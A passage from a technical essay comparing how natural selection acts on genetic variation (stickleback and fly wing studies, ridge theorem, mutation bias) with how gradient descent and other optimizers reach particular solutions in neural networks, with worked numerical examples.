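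If rare alleles with sizable effects supply most of the variation, selection keeps each allele at a frequency inversely proportional to the strength of selection against it, so the variance is proportional to 1/Γ. If equally many genes also affect each direction, GΓ is equal in all directions, as in Newton's method. A population under long stabilizing selection should therefore fall somewhere between plain gradient descent and Newton's method. Curvature still affects how fast it evolves, but less than the form of Lande's equation suggests.

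### Lines of least resistance

The prediction that early evolution follows the direction with the most genetic variance can be checked against real species. *Adaptive Radiation Along Genetic Lines of Least Resistance* (Schluter, 1996) calls this direction g_max and measures it in threespine sticklebacks from Enos Lake on Vancouver Island. Schluter crossed wild fish, raised their offspring in the laboratory and compared five traits between parents and offspring in 67 families. g_max accounted for 71 per cent of the additive genetic variance in these traits and ran from deep-bodied fish with wide mouths and few gill rakers (the comb-like structures that strain food from water) to slender fish with narrow mouths and many gill rakers.

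Stickleback populations and species in the region differed mainly along a direction only 18 degrees from g_max. Two random directions in a space of five traits would be about 68 degrees apart on average. Schluter also analyzed published data on Galápagos finches, sparrows, flycatchers and mice, and found an average angle of 35 degrees across these four groups and the sticklebacks. Species that differed in a direction far from g_max also tended to differ less, as with the collared and pied flycatchers.

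The sample is small, and all the finch comparisons use the genetic variance of a single species. A more interesting difficulty is that the pattern lasted much longer than the equation for GΓ predicts. Schluter estimated that it persisted between species that had separated about four million years ago, and although the angle tended to widen with time, the trend was not statistically significant. In Gomulkiewicz and Houle's model, the trait took some 45 generations to get halfway. Even a direction with a thousandth of that trait's genetic variance would need only about 45,000 generations, which for small birds and fish is a small part of four million years.

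Slow progress towards one fixed optimum is therefore a poor explanation. Schluter suggested that landscapes may have several peaks and that populations tend to climb the one closest to g_max, which would give g_max a lasting effect on where they end up. But he could not exclude the reverse explanation, that selection has long acted mostly along one direction and has shaped the genetic variance to match. In a lake with plankton and bottom-dwelling prey, for instance, selection might favour sticklebacks at both extremes of form and so maintain the variation between them.

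### Fly wings and the rate paradox

A much larger dataset shows the same alignment more precisely and makes it harder to explain. In *Mutation predicts 40 million years of fly wing evolution*, Houle, Bolstad and colleagues (2017) measured the positions of 12 vein intersections on more than 50,000 wings from 112 species of the fruit fly family and five outgroup taxa. For each direction of wing shape, they estimated the variance that new mutations produce, the standing genetic variance within a population, and the rate at which species have diverged.

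On logarithmic scales, the slope of divergence against mutational variance was 1.02, and mutational variance accounted for 92 per cent of the differences in divergence between directions. A direction with ten times the mutational variance had therefore diverged about ten times as much. Standing genetic variance predicted divergence almost as well.

Wings have evolved extraordinarily slowly in every direction, which weakens this otherwise strong evidence that scarce variation holds evolution back. If there were no selection and species drifted apart by chance, the variance between them would grow by twice the new mutational variance each generation. Houle and colleagues found that it grew at less than one ten-thousandth of that rate, assuming ten generations a year. At the mutation rate they measured, 187 generations would supply as much variance as a million years of wing evolution produced.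 Breeders who select on wing shape in the laboratory can move it by several genetic standard deviations within tens of generations, whereas in the wild it moved by an average of 0.7 genetic standard deviations per million years.

The flies therefore had far more variation than they used, even in the directions that had the least. None of the standard models that Houle and colleagues compared fits all the results. Pure drift predicts the slope, but it also predicts much faster evolution than observed. Models in which species follow a moving optimum can predict slow enough evolution, but most predict that mutational variance hardly affects divergence.

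The constraint explanation could still hold if most mutations affecting wings do harm elsewhere in the body, so that selection cannot use them. Houle and colleagues found that counting only variation that leaves the other measured wing traits unchanged reduces the usable amount about tenfold, which is far too little to explain the gap. Rohner and Berger (2025), in *Macroevolution along developmental lines of least resistance in fly wings*, looked for harm outside the wing by rearing 71 genetic lines of the fly *Sepsis punctum*. They found no relationship between wing shape and longevity, speed of development, survival, body size or early reproductive success, though they note that the experiment could have missed subtle effects. They also extended the alignment to 933 species and 185 million years of evolution, and found a correlation of 0.89 between mutational variance and divergence. They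 favour the view that selection on combinations of wing traits has shaped both development and divergence.

The unevenness seems to come from development and not only from which alleles are common. An earlier study, *Developmental bias predicts 60 million years of wing shape evolution*, estimated how accidents of development affect wing shape in the fly *Sepsis punctum* by comparing the left and right wings of each fly, which share a genome and an environment. The pattern of these differences predicted 76 per cent of the differences in mutational variance between directions in fruit flies, whose ancestors split from those of *Sepsis* about 64 million years ago. This suggests that much of the structure in G = JMJᵀ comes from J.

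*Persistent selection on size explains micro- and macroevolutionary alignments in fly wings* (Cai, 2026) offers a simpler account. Selection on wing size alone also removes alleles that change shape, because most of them change size too. Cai simulated 20 populations of 500 individuals for 20,000 generations, using the measured mutational variances. Shape divergence stayed aligned with mutational variance, and strong selection on size slowed it about a hundredfold. Selection on one trait can therefore produce both the alignment and slow divergence. The simulated slowdown is still much smaller than the ten-thousandfold shortfall in real wings, although simulations with other population sizes or stronger selection might narrow the gap.

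Cai's data are also consistent with selection eroding variance where fitness is steep. In fruit flies, standing genetic variance in wing size was 72 times the variance that mutation adds per generation, the lowest ratio of all 25 traits. The median for shape traits was 347 times. In the simulations, the selected trait always had the lowest ratio. However, Cai inferred that size is under the strongest selection partly from this same low ratio, which weakens the result as a test of erosion. Measuring selection on size and shape directly would be a better test.

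### The order in which networks learn

Gradient descent also has lines of least resistance, and the theory of them is exact for deep linear networks. These networks pass their input through several layers of weights with no nonlinear step between them. They can compute only what a single layer could, but they learn differently because their weights multiply one another.

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning in deep linear neural networks*, split the training data into independent associations between patterns of inputs and patterns of outputs, each with a strength s. In a network with one hidden layer, the learned strength u of an association is the product of two weights, a and b. If the inputs are uncorrelated and equally variable, and the weights start small and equal, u grows at the rate

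du/dt = 2u(s − u)/τ

where τ is one over the learning rate. The factor s − u is the remaining error, which plays the part of β. The factor 2u is the kernel, because a product ab responds to gradient steps in its two weights with strength a² + b², and this equals 2u when a and b are equal. The kernel therefore starts near zero and grows as the network learns the association.

The result is a long plateau followed by a rapid rise, and the time to learn an association is roughly proportional to 1/s. Suppose one association has strength s = 1, another has s = 0.1, and both start at u = 0.001. The network has half learned the strong one after about 3.5τ and the weak one after about 23τ. At 5.8τ, the strong one has reached 99 per cent of its final value and the weak one 3 per cent.

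A network with a single layer of weights, trained on the same data, learns half of each association after 0.7τ, so depth alone causes the deep network to learn the strong association first. The curvature of the loss in output space is the same for both associations and both networks, but the kernel differs. In the deep network, it grows faster for the strong association.

Saxe and colleagues compared the formula with simulations on 32 items, each with 1,000 features, arranged in a family tree with five levels of branching. The predicted curves closely matched those of linear networks that started from small random weights. They also matched those of networks with a nonlinear hidden layer, though Saxe and colleagues warn that this result probably depends on the task. In data of this kind, broad distinctions between groups of items are the strongest associations, so the networks learn them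 before finer ones. The review *Neural networks* (2023) notes that deep linear networks reproduce children's similar progression from broad to narrow categories.

*Make Haste Slowly* (2025) extends the approach to more realistic networks with ReLU units, which pass on positive signals and block negative ones. It builds its theory from modules whose learning can be calculated as in linear networks. It also notes that depth favours solutions made of few independent associations, as we would expect if training stops after the network has learned the strong associations but before it has learned the weak ones.

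Hazelden, Driscoll and colleagues (2026) find in *The Global Empirical NTK* that a network's own activity can also make some directions slow. When a layer of weights receives the activity v, a gradient step changes those weights in proportion to v. The step therefore affects the layer's response to another activity v′ only to the extent that v and v′ overlap. If all the activity at the start of training lies in a few patterns, gradient descent can then make only a few kinds of correction. They found that recurrent networks, which update an internal state as they process a sequence, learned parts of the target very slowly when the networks' initial activity over the sequence represented those parts poorly. Widening the networks did not remove this limit, because the effective number of independent patterns over time levelled off. Their analysis describes the kernel at one moment of training,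 and activity changes as the network learns, so a direction that is slow at first may later become fast.

### The step-size limit

A larger step size speeds up slow directions, but steep directions limit how large it can be. If ηλ is greater than 2, the factor 1 − ηλ is below −1, and each step overshoots the minimum and leaves a larger error than before. With η = 0.1, this happens when λ exceeds 20. At λ = 25 the factor is −1.5, and ten steps multiply the error by about 58.

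Under plain gradient descent, the steepest direction therefore limits how fast the error can shrink in all the others. If it is κ times as curved as some shallow direction, halving the error in the shallow one takes at least about 0.35κ steps, or 35,000 steps for κ = 100,000. A preconditioner can help by making the curvatures more equal.

The largest curvature in a network's parameter space changes during training. Cohen and colleagues (2021), cited in *Fruit of Preterition*, described networks in which this curvature rises to about 2/η and then stays close to that value while the loss continues to fall unevenly. They called this the edge of stability.

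The product of two weights shows how a network can stay near the limit without diverging. Let the loss be ½(ab − 1)², which is zero wherever ab = 1. On this ridge, the curvature across it is a² + b². At (1, 1) the curvature is 2, but at (5, 0.2) it is just over 25, so gradient descent with η = 0.1 can settle at the first point and not at the second. With infinitely small steps, a² − b² would never change, as Saxe and colleagues show. A step of finite size multiplies it by 1 − η²r², where r = ab − 1 is the current error. Moderate overshoots therefore bring the two weights closer in size, which lowers the curvature until the oscillation dies down. (Step size thus also affects which of several perfect solutions training can reach, including how flat a minimum it finds.)

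A population near a bell-shaped fitness peak has no such limit. If the squared width of the peak is w² and the total variance of the trait is V, then Γ = 1/(w² + V). The genetic variance G cannot exceed V, so GΓ is always less than 1 and the trait average never overshoots the peak. A more variable population takes larger steps, but it also spreads over more of the peak, which reduces the average slope across the population. Gradient descent can overshoot because the developer sets the step size independently of the curvature.

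### When does slow mean never?

A rate of exactly zero can come from either H or Θ, and the remedy depends on which. In the example of the line, Θ has rows (2, 4) and (4, 10) for the outputs at x = 1 and x = 3, but the loss covers only the first output, so H has 1 and 0 on its diagonal. ΘH then has rows (2, 0) and (4, 0) and eigenvalues 2 and 0. If only the output at x = 3 is wrong, training never corrects it, even though its kernel entry of 10 means it would be easy to move. Adding a training example at x = 3 would fix this. If the zero comes from Θ instead, as with an absolute constraint in G, no choice of loss can move the outputs in that direction until the kernel changes.

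Limited capacity can also make the exclusion of weaker associations permanent, even with further training. Saxe and colleagues show that if a deep linear network has fewer hidden units than there are associations to learn, its only stable solution contains the strongest ones, up to the number of hidden units.

When a direction changes slowly, the total change depends on the rate multiplied by the training time. After n steps of plain gradient descent with learning rate η, the parameters have hardly changed along directions whose curvature is well below 1/(ηn). Training ten times as long lowers that threshold tenfold, so whether a developer sees the change can depend on how long they train.

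A population never catches up with an optimum that keeps moving. If the optimum moves by v per generation and the population closes a fraction k of the distance each generation, the population settles v/k behind. With the earlier rates of 0.09 and 0.01 and an optimum that moves by 0.02, it trails by about 0.2 in the joint direction and by 2 in the opposed one. At a curvature of 0.05, the lag of 2 keeps average fitness about 10 per cent lower than it would be at the optimum. A population that would otherwise grow by less than that per generation shrinks towards extinction.

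When the kernel can grow, slow early progress in a direction is a poor guide to later progress. In the deep linear example, the weak association starts at 1 per cent of its final strength and reaches about 7 per cent after 10τ. Linear extrapolation from these two points gives 19 per cent after 30τ, but the actual figure is 80 per cent.

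## Which of many equally good solutions does the process reach?

*Rapid evolution of quantitative traits* notes that a population with unequal genetic variances takes an indirect path to a single peak but still reaches it. On a ridge, selection stops wherever the population first arrives, so nothing corrects the detour and the genetic covariance matrix G has a lasting effect on the traits.

In a hypothetical lizard population, survival depends on total leg length but not on how that length is divided between the upper and lower segments. The best leg is 5 millimetres longer than the present average. Adding all 5 to one segment or 2.5 to each would give the same fitness. Extra length is equally valuable in either segment, so the selection gradient is always β = (s, s), where s falls to zero as the leg approaches its best length.

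Suppose the upper segment has a genetic variance of 4 and the lower one 1, with no covariance, so G = diag(4, 1). Under Lande's equation, the segments then change by (4s, s) each generation. The ratio of these changes is constant, so the population stops at (4, 1). With equal variances it would stop at (2.5, 2.5). Fitness is the same at both points, so genetic constraint here is an implicit bias in the strict sense.

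### The ridge theorem

For any constant G with some variance in every direction, selection stops at the ridge point with the smallest value of dᵀG⁻¹d, where d is the total change in the traits. If the covariances are zero, this quantity is the sum of the squared changes, each measured in genetic standard deviations. The lizards' segments have genetic standard deviations of 2 and 1 millimetres, so for the change (4, 1) the quantity is 2² + 1² = 5, compared with about 7.8 for (2.5, 2.5) and 6.25 for (5, 0).

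The proof takes a few lines. Let fitness depend only on cᵀz, where c = (1, 1) for the lizards. Every selection gradient is then a multiple of c, so the total change is d = SGc for some number S, and G⁻¹d = Sc. Any other point on the ridge is d + u, where cᵀu = 0. Therefore

(d + u)ᵀG⁻¹(d + u) = dᵀG⁻¹d + 2Scᵀu + uᵀG⁻¹u = dᵀG⁻¹d + uᵀG⁻¹u

and the last term is positive unless u is zero.

The strength of selection affects how fast the population reaches its endpoint, but not where the endpoint is. Covariance does change the endpoint: if the variances are still 4 and 1 but the covariance is −1.5, the population stops at (6.25, −1.25). The lower segment ends up shorter than it began, even though selection favoured lengthening it in every generation. An absolute constraint can also determine the final traits without reducing final fitness. If the upper segment has no genetic variance, the population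 stops at (0, 5).

*Variation in mutational (co)variances* describes the standard way to estimate the selection gradients summed over generations, which is to multiply the total change by G⁻¹. For the lizards, this converts the change (4, 1) to (1, 1), which correctly implies equal selection on both segments, provided G has stayed the same. A biologist who saw only the change might conclude that selection had favoured the upper segment four times as strongly.

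### Gradient descent and the smallest norm

The same argument explains why gradient descent on the line y = ax + b, with one training example at x = 1, stopped at a = b = 1. Let X be a table with one row of inputs for each training example, y the list of targets and θ the list of parameters. The gradient of the squared error is always a combination of the rows of X. If θ starts at zero, it therefore ends at θ = Xᵀv for some list of numbers v. Any other perfect fit is θ + u, where Xu = 0, and so

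|θ + u|² = |θ|² + 2vᵀXu + |u|² = |θ|² + |u|²

Gradient descent has thus found the perfect fit with the smallest norm, meaning the smallest sum of squared parameters. *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues, 2018) extends this argument to random batches of examples and to momentum. From any other start, plain gradient descent finds the perfect fit closest to that start. If the line started with slope 2 and intercept −2, it would end with slope 3 and intercept −1, and predict 8 at x = 3 instead of 4.

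A fixed preconditioner P plays the part of G. Amari, Ba and colleagues (2020), in *When Does Preconditioning Help or Hurt Generalization?*, show that preconditioned training from zero reaches

θ = PXᵀ(XPXᵀ)⁻¹y

which is the perfect fit with the smallest θᵀP⁻¹θ. With P = diag(4, 1), the line ends at a = 1.6 and b = 0.4 and predicts 5.2 at x = 3. The parameters have changed in the same 4:1 ratio as the lizards' segments.

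That ridge lies in parameter space, but the theorem also applies in output space, with the tangent kernel Θ in place of G. The loss depends on the line's output at x = 1 and is flat in its output at x = 3. Of all the output changes d that raise the output at x = 1 by 2, d = (2, 4) has the smallest dᵀΘ⁻¹d, which is why plain gradient descent predicts 4 at x = 3. So for a model with a constant kernel, genetic constraint and implicit bias match exactly.

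Some preconditioners leave the endpoint unchanged. Amari and colleagues consider one that divides the gradient by the curvature computed from the training inputs. It makes the rates of learning more equal, but each step is still a combination of those inputs, so training from zero still finds the solution with the smallest norm. Dividing by the curvature of the whole population of possible inputs generally leads to a different fit. In their linear model, that fit predicts new cases better when the labels are noisy or when the target depends on features that vary little, while plain gradient descent does better when the labels are clean and the target is spread evenly over the features.

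The theorem can explain where an optimizer or a population ended up only if we have estimated the matrix separately. According to *To Each Optimizer a Norm, To Each Norm its Generalization* (2020), any perfect fit that an optimizer finds is the minimum-norm solution under some norm. Similarly, for every point on the ridge, including (1, 4) and (7, −2), some valid G would take the lizards there from (0, 0).

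### How loss and parameterization change the preference

The smallest-norm result holds only for losses that reach their minimum at finite parameter values, and the usual classification losses do not. If a linear classifier sorts every training example correctly, doubling its parameters makes its predictions more confident and lowers the loss, so the parameters grow without limit and only their direction can converge. As Gunasekar and colleagues recount, Soudry and colleagues proved in 2017 that gradient descent converges to the maximum-margin direction. The margin is the smallest score by which the classifier gets any training example right, with the norm of the parameters held fixed.

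This preference no longer depends on the starting point, but it can take a very long time to appear. The difference from the limit shrinks roughly as one over the logarithm of the number of steps, so halving the difference left after a thousand steps takes about a million steps.

The margin that training maximizes depends on the optimizer. If the only training example has features (2, 1) and the label "yes", gradient descent tends towards parameters in the ratio 2:1. Sign descent changes every parameter by the same amount at each step, so it reaches a ratio of 1:1. Both solutions classify the example correctly, but they disagree on a new case with features (1, −1.5). Gradient descent's parameters give it a score of 0.5, which means "yes", and sign descent's give it −0.5, which means "no". Fan, Schmidt and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *Implicit bias of Normalized Steepest Descent in Multiclass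 Classification*, prove that sign descent maximizes the margin relative to the largest single parameter, and that Adam does the same without the small stability constant that prevents division by zero.

The way a developer writes the model matters as well. Suppose the parameters form a two-by-two table W and the training data require only that 2W₁₁ + W₂₂ = 2. We can train W directly or write it as a product of two tables, W = UVᵀ, and train U and V. Both versions can represent exactly the same W. Spectral descent, a third method, trains W directly but gives each independent component of the gradient equal strength. All three fit perfectly and leave the other two entries at zero:

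| Method | W₁₁ | W₂₂ | What it keeps small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent on W | 0.8 | 0.4 | sum of squares |
| Gradient descent on U and V | 0.995 | 0.010 | sum of the entries |
| Spectral descent | 0.667 | 0.667 | largest entry |

The second row assumes that U and V start equal, with W₁₁ and W₂₂ both at 0.0001. An entry that is a product of two weights grows in proportion to its current size, as in the deep linear networks of Saxe and colleagues. The first entry grows by a factor of nearly 10,000 and the second by about 100. The result is close to a table of rank one, in which a single pattern generates every entry. In biological terms, G is not constant, because a trait becomes more variable as it increases.

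For squared loss, Gunasekar and colleagues conjectured in 2017 that training the factors finds the table with the smallest nuclear norm (the sum of the strengths of its independent components), which tends to mean low rank. The conjecture assumes infinitely small starting values and steps, and Li and colleagues proved it under a further condition on the data.

### Spectral methods

Muon, an optimizer that has attracted interest for training large language models, approximates spectral descent. Fan and colleagues prove that exact spectral descent maximizes the margin relative to the strongest component of W. But *From Spectral to Frobenius* (Wu, Mansouri and Zhu, 2026) proves that Muon in its usual form eventually converges to the same direction as gradient descent. Muon divides the gradient by the gradient's size plus a constant of 10⁻⁷. Once the classifier is so close to perfect that the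 gradient is much smaller than this constant, Muon is dividing by a nearly fixed number. Its remaining operations are almost linear for such small inputs, so its steps become almost proportional to gradient descent steps.

This has little bearing on actual language models, whose gradients do not normally come near 10⁻⁷. The theorem also requires very small steps, below about one billionth for training examples of size 1 and Muon's default settings without momentum. Fan and colleagues saw a similar switch in experiments with Adam, which first favoured its own margin and only later that of gradient descent. They attribute the late phase to unrealistically long training. The earlier bias is probably the relevant one in practice for both optimizers.

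Even a developer who knows the optimizer may be unable to predict the solution. Braun, Hashimoto and Imaizumi (2026), in *Overfitting of Spectral Gradient Descent*, point out that several directions can share the largest spectral margin. They simulated 100 training examples that combined a shared signal with an individual mark, and gave each example a 45 per cent chance of a wrong label. A classifier could fit the wrong labels only by memorizing the marks. When all the marks lay along one common direction, spectral descent classified new cases almost perfectly and gradient descent did hardly better than chance. When the marks pointed in many directions, gradient descent did much better. Both methods fitted every training label after a single step, so a developer could not have used the training loss to choose between them.

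### Theorems and observations

The proofs so far concern linear models or products of two matrices. Fan and colleagues cite a weaker theorem for some nonlinear networks, those in which multiplying all parameters by a factor multiplies the output by a fixed power of that factor. In these networks, steepest descent methods approach points that satisfy the first-order conditions for a maximum margin, but such points need not have the largest margin.

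For larger networks, the evidence is mostly observational. Gunasekar and colleagues cite a 2017 finding by Wilson and colleagues that networks trained by adaptive methods such as Adam tended to generalize worse than those trained by stochastic gradient descent with momentum, even when both fitted the training data perfectly. Amari and colleagues mention later studies in which adaptive or second-order methods did about as well. Amari and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate other networks. The trends matched their linear theory, though they say they have not established a rigorous connection between the two.

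These observations show that the optimizer can affect which solution training reaches, but they do not show that training a large network minimizes any particular norm. Language models do not fit their pretraining data perfectly, so two optimizers may also produce different models because training stopped at different distances from the minimum, rather than because the optimizers lead to different points on a ridge of equally good solutions.

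### Are real ridges flat?

The ridge theorem also requires the fitness ridge to be exactly flat. *Concordance between stabilizing sexual selection, intraspecific variation, and interspecific divergence in Phymata* reports a possible example in an insect. Three traits under sexual selection showed no significant directional selection, and the significant curvature lay mainly along one axis. But the other axes may have curvature that the study did not detect, and some trait values might improve survival even where they make no difference to mating success.

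A very slight slope along the ridge is enough to undo the bias. Suppose the logarithm of the lizards' fitness falls by 0.005 times the squared error in leg length, plus 0.00005 times the squared difference between the changes in the two segments. With G = diag(4, 1), the population halves its distance to the ridge about every 14 generations and arrives near (4, 1). It then moves slowly towards (2.5, 2.5), halving the difference between the two changes about every 2,200 generations. After 10,000 generations the influence of G has almost gone, even though fitness at (4, 1) is less than 0.05 per cent below the maximum, a gap that a field study could hardly detect.

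Overparameterized networks satisfy this condition better than organisms do. Their surplus of parameters makes some directions exactly flat, unless the developer adds a term such as weight decay, which penalizes large parameters. (For the line, a tiny amount of weight decay would favour the same point that gradient descent reaches from zero.)

*Apparent stabilizing selection explains micro- and macroevolution of Drosophila wings* found that stabilizing selection on wing shape in a laboratory population of fruit flies was proportional to standing genetic variance, so the fitness landscape was least flat in the directions with the most variation. The proposed explanation is that variants that change wing shape also affect other traits that matter for fitness. If so, genetic changes that move a population along a ridge in the measured traits may still change its fitness.

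Ridges also move when the best leg length changes. If nothing else changes, the lizards move back and forth along the same line and return to (0, 0) whenever the old length becomes best again. If selection in some years also favours an upper segment that has grown by exactly 1 millimetre more than the lower one, only (3, 2) meets both conditions, and G no longer affects the endpoint.

### When G changes

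*Variation in mutational (co)variances* holds that G cannot stay stable over tens to hundreds of generations, even without selection, because mutation and drift change its orientation unpredictably. *Evolvability and constraint in the evolution of three-dimensional flower morphology* points to a growing number of studies in which the structure of G seems to last, but calls the question largely unresolved. Changes in G can affect where a population stops. If the lizards' variances switch from (4, 1) to (1, 4) when the leg is halfway to its best length, the population stops at (2.5, 2.5), as it would if the variances had been equal throughout.

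Selection can also use up variance without changing the endpoint. In a large asexual population with normally distributed traits and no new mutation, selection on leg length removes only the variance in leg length. The response weakens, but the segments still change in the ratio 4:1, so the population still approaches (4, 1).

After long selection on a ridge, the bias depends more on mutation than on the original G. In the simple asexual model, mutation adds a matrix m to G in each generation and selection removes γGccᵀG, where γ is the curvature across the ridge. The direction of response, Gc, stops changing only when it is parallel to mc. If mutation adds equal variance to both segments, a later change in the best leg length will alter them equally, whatever G was at the start. If it adds four times as much to the upper segment, the ratio will again be 4:1.

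### Movement along the ridge

Drift continues after selection has stopped changing the average traits. In a population of N breeding adults, chance moves these averages each generation with covariance G/N. For the lizards, selection quickly corrects any change in leg length, but not a change in how that length is divided between the two segments. With 1,000 adults and G held at diag(4, 1), the typical displacement of each segment along the ridge reaches 1.5 millimetres after about 2,800 generations, which is as far as (4, 1) is from (2.5, 2.5). Drift has no preferred direction here, so many separate populations would still average (4, 1), but any one of them could be far from it.

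Several studies describe populations drifting among mechanisms that produce the same traits. *System drift and speciation* (Schiffman and Ralph, 2021) models how a gene network drifts through the set of networks with identical behaviour. In simulations of plant development, *System drift in the evolution of plant meristem development* took populations that had already reached a fitness plateau, split each into five copies and let them evolve for 50,000 more generations. Median fitness hardly changed, but the regulatory mechanisms kept changing. Moving among these equivalent genotypes is comparable to swapping two internal units in a neural network, which leaves its output unchanged.

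Batch noise in training arises because gradients differ between examples, whereas genetic drift arises because the number of parents is finite. In a linear model, batch noise never moves the parameters along the ridge, since every batch gradient is a combination of training inputs, which are all perpendicular to the ridge. The noise vanishes at a perfect fit because every example's gradient is zero.

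In a nonlinear model, batch noise can push the weights in a consistent direction. Suppose the output is a product of two weights, ab, and two examples have the same input but targets of 0.5 and 1.5. The average loss is lowest anywhere on the ridge ab = 1, but the error on each example is still about 0.5 there. As with the overshooting weights at the edge of stability, a step on an example with error r multiplies a² − b² by 1 − η²r². With a learning rate of η = 0.1, the difference shrinks by at least 0.25 per cent per step on average and halves within about 280 steps. Weights that start at (2, 0.5) therefore move towards (1, 1), where the loss is less sharply curved. Pure drift would not move the weights towards a particular point, although a random walk spends more time in the wider parts of a ridge, and so with functions that occupy more parameter space.

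Noise in how individuals develop is a closer biological counterpart. It scatters individuals to both sides of the ridge, so their average fitness depends on both the ridge's height and how steeply fitness falls away from it. *Survival of the Curviest* simulated 22 populations on a curved ridge with developmental and environmental noise. Populations that started close enough to a corner moved to it, and those already there tended to stay. The simulations ran for ten million generations on an unchanging landscape, which few real populations are likely to experience.

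## Does it matter which variants are easy to produce?

Lande's equation describes how a population responds to selection on the variation it already has. If no individual carries the best variant, that variant cannot spread until a mutation produces it, and an inferior one may spread in the meantime. A variant that tends to appear soon is called accessible, but "accessible" can refer to three properties that do not always occur together.

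A variant can be accessible in three senses, which a single position in a protein can illustrate. DNA specifies each amino acid, a building block of proteins, with a codon of three letters. Six codons encode the amino acid leucine, but only one, TGG, encodes tryptophan. First, accessibility can mean how often a particular mutation occurs. Transitions, which swap chemically similar letters such as C and T, usually occur more often than transversions, such as T to G. Second, it can mean how many genotypes encode a variant, which makes leucine six times as accessible as tryptophan. Third, it can mean that a path of small improvements, or at least of harmless steps, leads to the variant. For example, a gene with the leucine codon CTG needs two mutations to reach TGG. If the first mutation produces TTG, the protein stays the same, because TTG also encodes leucine. The other path goes through CGG,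 which puts arginine in the protein. If arginine ruins the protein, selection will usually remove the mutant before the second mutation occurs.

*Distribution of mutation rates challenges evolutionary predictability* points out that a gene may seem to mutate often only because many different mutations in it produce the same visible result. The mutation rate is therefore easily confused with the number of genotypes that produce that result.

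### Mutation bias in adaptation

Many biologists used to think that mutation could not influence the direction of adaptation. *Understanding bias in the introduction of variation as an evolutionary cause* (Stoltzfus, 2018) describes how the Modern Synthesis, which combined Darwin's theory with genetics in the twentieth century, defined evolution as a shift in the frequencies of existing alleles. Under that definition, the mutation that first introduces an allele is not a cause of evolution.

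Yampolsky and Stoltzfus (2001), in *Bias in the Introduction of Variation as an Orienting Factor in Evolution*, used a simple population-genetic model to show that a mutational bias can strongly influence adaptation even at low mutation rates. An older numerical argument held that it could not. If mutation turns allele A into allele B in one copy per million each generation, and A has a fitness advantage of 1 per cent, selection keeps B at a frequency of about one in ten thousand, and mutation is far too weak to push it higher. As Yampolsky and Stoltzfus explain, this argument assumes that both alleles are already present in the population.

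If neither allele A nor allele B is present at the start, the outcome depends on which becomes established first. In a population of N individuals with one copy of each gene, mutation produces Nμ copies of a new allele per generation, where μ is the mutation rate. Each copy has a probability of about 2s of surviving the early period when it could be lost by chance, where s is its fitness advantage. Copies that will eventually take over therefore appear at a rate of about 2Nμs per generation. If A arises ten times as often as B but B has twice the advantage, A becomes established first about five times in six. If many copies of both were present at the start, B would almost always take over.

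The bias therefore matters most when Nμ is small. *Constructive neutral evolution* makes this point against the older view, which expected mutation to be influential when mutation rates are high. *Mutation bias and the predictability of evolution* describes the opposite case, in which populations adapt by recombining abundant existing alleles and recurrent mutation is only a weak pressure.

In *Mutational Biases Influence Parallel Adaptation*, Stoltzfus and McCandlish (2017) looked for the effect in real proteins. They collected amino acid changes that were probably adaptive and had occurred independently more than once, in nature or in the laboratory. Each DNA letter can undergo one transition and two transversions, so we would expect transversions to be common if mutation rates made no difference. In their data, transitions were much more frequent than a model without mutational effects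 predicts.

Another explanation is that transitions may be beneficial more often. Experiments that alter the mutation process itself avoid this problem. *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory* reviews work by Deepa Agashe and colleagues, who modified the DNA replication machinery of the bacterium *E. coli*. Strains that favoured normally rare types of mutation had access to a broader set of beneficial mutations, while strains that exaggerated the usual bias had up to ten times fewer. One plausible reason is that the common mutations had already occurred in the bacteria's ancestors, and selection had kept the beneficial ones. These results concern the supply of beneficial mutations, so they support only the first half of the argument. The second half depends on the race between alleles.

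*Mutational hotspots lead to robust but suboptimal adaptive outcomes in certain environments* reports that a hotspot, a site that mutates unusually often, gives quick and repeatable access to a useful trait but can mask fitter mutations elsewhere. Whether this is a disadvantage depends on the environment.

### The arrival of the frequent

Even if every letter of DNA mutated at the same rate, some traits would appear much more often than others. For example, of the 54 possible single-letter mutations to the six leucine codons, six produce the amino acid phenylalanine and only one produces tryptophan.

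Schaper and Louis (2014), in *The arrival of the frequent*, call this probability φ and use it to calculate how long a population waits for a new phenotype. In a diverse population, the median wait in generations is

T = ln 2 / (NLμφ)

where L is the number of letters in the genotype and μ is now the mutation rate per letter. The product NLμ is roughly the number of new mutants per generation. With 100 individuals, 20 letters and a mutation rate of 10⁻⁵, a phenotype with φ = 0.01 takes about 3,500 generations to appear. One with φ = 10⁻⁸ takes about 3.5 billion.

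Schaper and Louis tested the formula on RNA, a chain molecule that folds into a shape determined by its sequence. The roughly 1.1 trillion possible 20-letter sequences fold into only 11,219 shapes. A simulated population started with one of the most common shapes, from which single mutations could lead to 8,638 others. The most frequent of these appeared after about 1,000 generations. After two billion generations, 3,705 had still not appeared, and Schaper and Louis estimated that finding them all would take over ten trillion generations.

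Discovery was about fourteen times slower than the formula implies. In such a small population, nearly all individuals have the same sequence at any one time, and neighbouring sequences tend to have similar mutants. But the wait remained roughly proportional to 1/φ. The other 2,580 shapes had a φ of zero, although some of them are common among RNA sequences as a whole. So a shape with many genotypes is not necessarily accessible from a particular starting point.

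In another simulation, 1,000 individuals started with a shape from which 6.7 per cent of mutations led to shape 1 and 0.15 per cent to shape 2. Both were improvements, and Schaper and Louis varied how much fitter shape 2 was. Shape 1 was much more likely to take over, even when shape 2 was far fitter. The 2Nμs calculation gives a similar answer. If shape 2's advantage is ten times as large, shape 1 should still win about four times in five, because mutations produce it 45 times as often. No single mutation leads from shape 1 to shape 2, so a population that adopts shape 1 is on a separate peak.

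### Simplicity bias

To learn much about evolution in general from the arrival of the frequent, we need to know which phenotypes are frequent. Johnston, Dingle and colleagues (2022), in *Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution*, argue that frequent phenotypes tend to be simple. They compare the genotype to a computer program and mutation to a monkey at the keyboard. To type "01" 500 times, the monkey would have to hit 1,000 correct keys. If a computer runs whatever the monkey types, 21 correct keys are enough to write an instruction that prints "01" 500 times.

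Algorithmic information theory makes this precise. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of an output x is the length of the shortest program that produces it. Hamzi and Dingle (2024), in *Simplicity bias, algorithmic probability, and the random logistic map*, give the classic result, known as the coding theorem, for a general-purpose computer that runs random programs. The probability of x is 2 to the power −K(x), up to a constant factor. No algorithm can calculate K in general, and organisms are not general-purpose computers, so Johnston and colleagues use a weaker bound:

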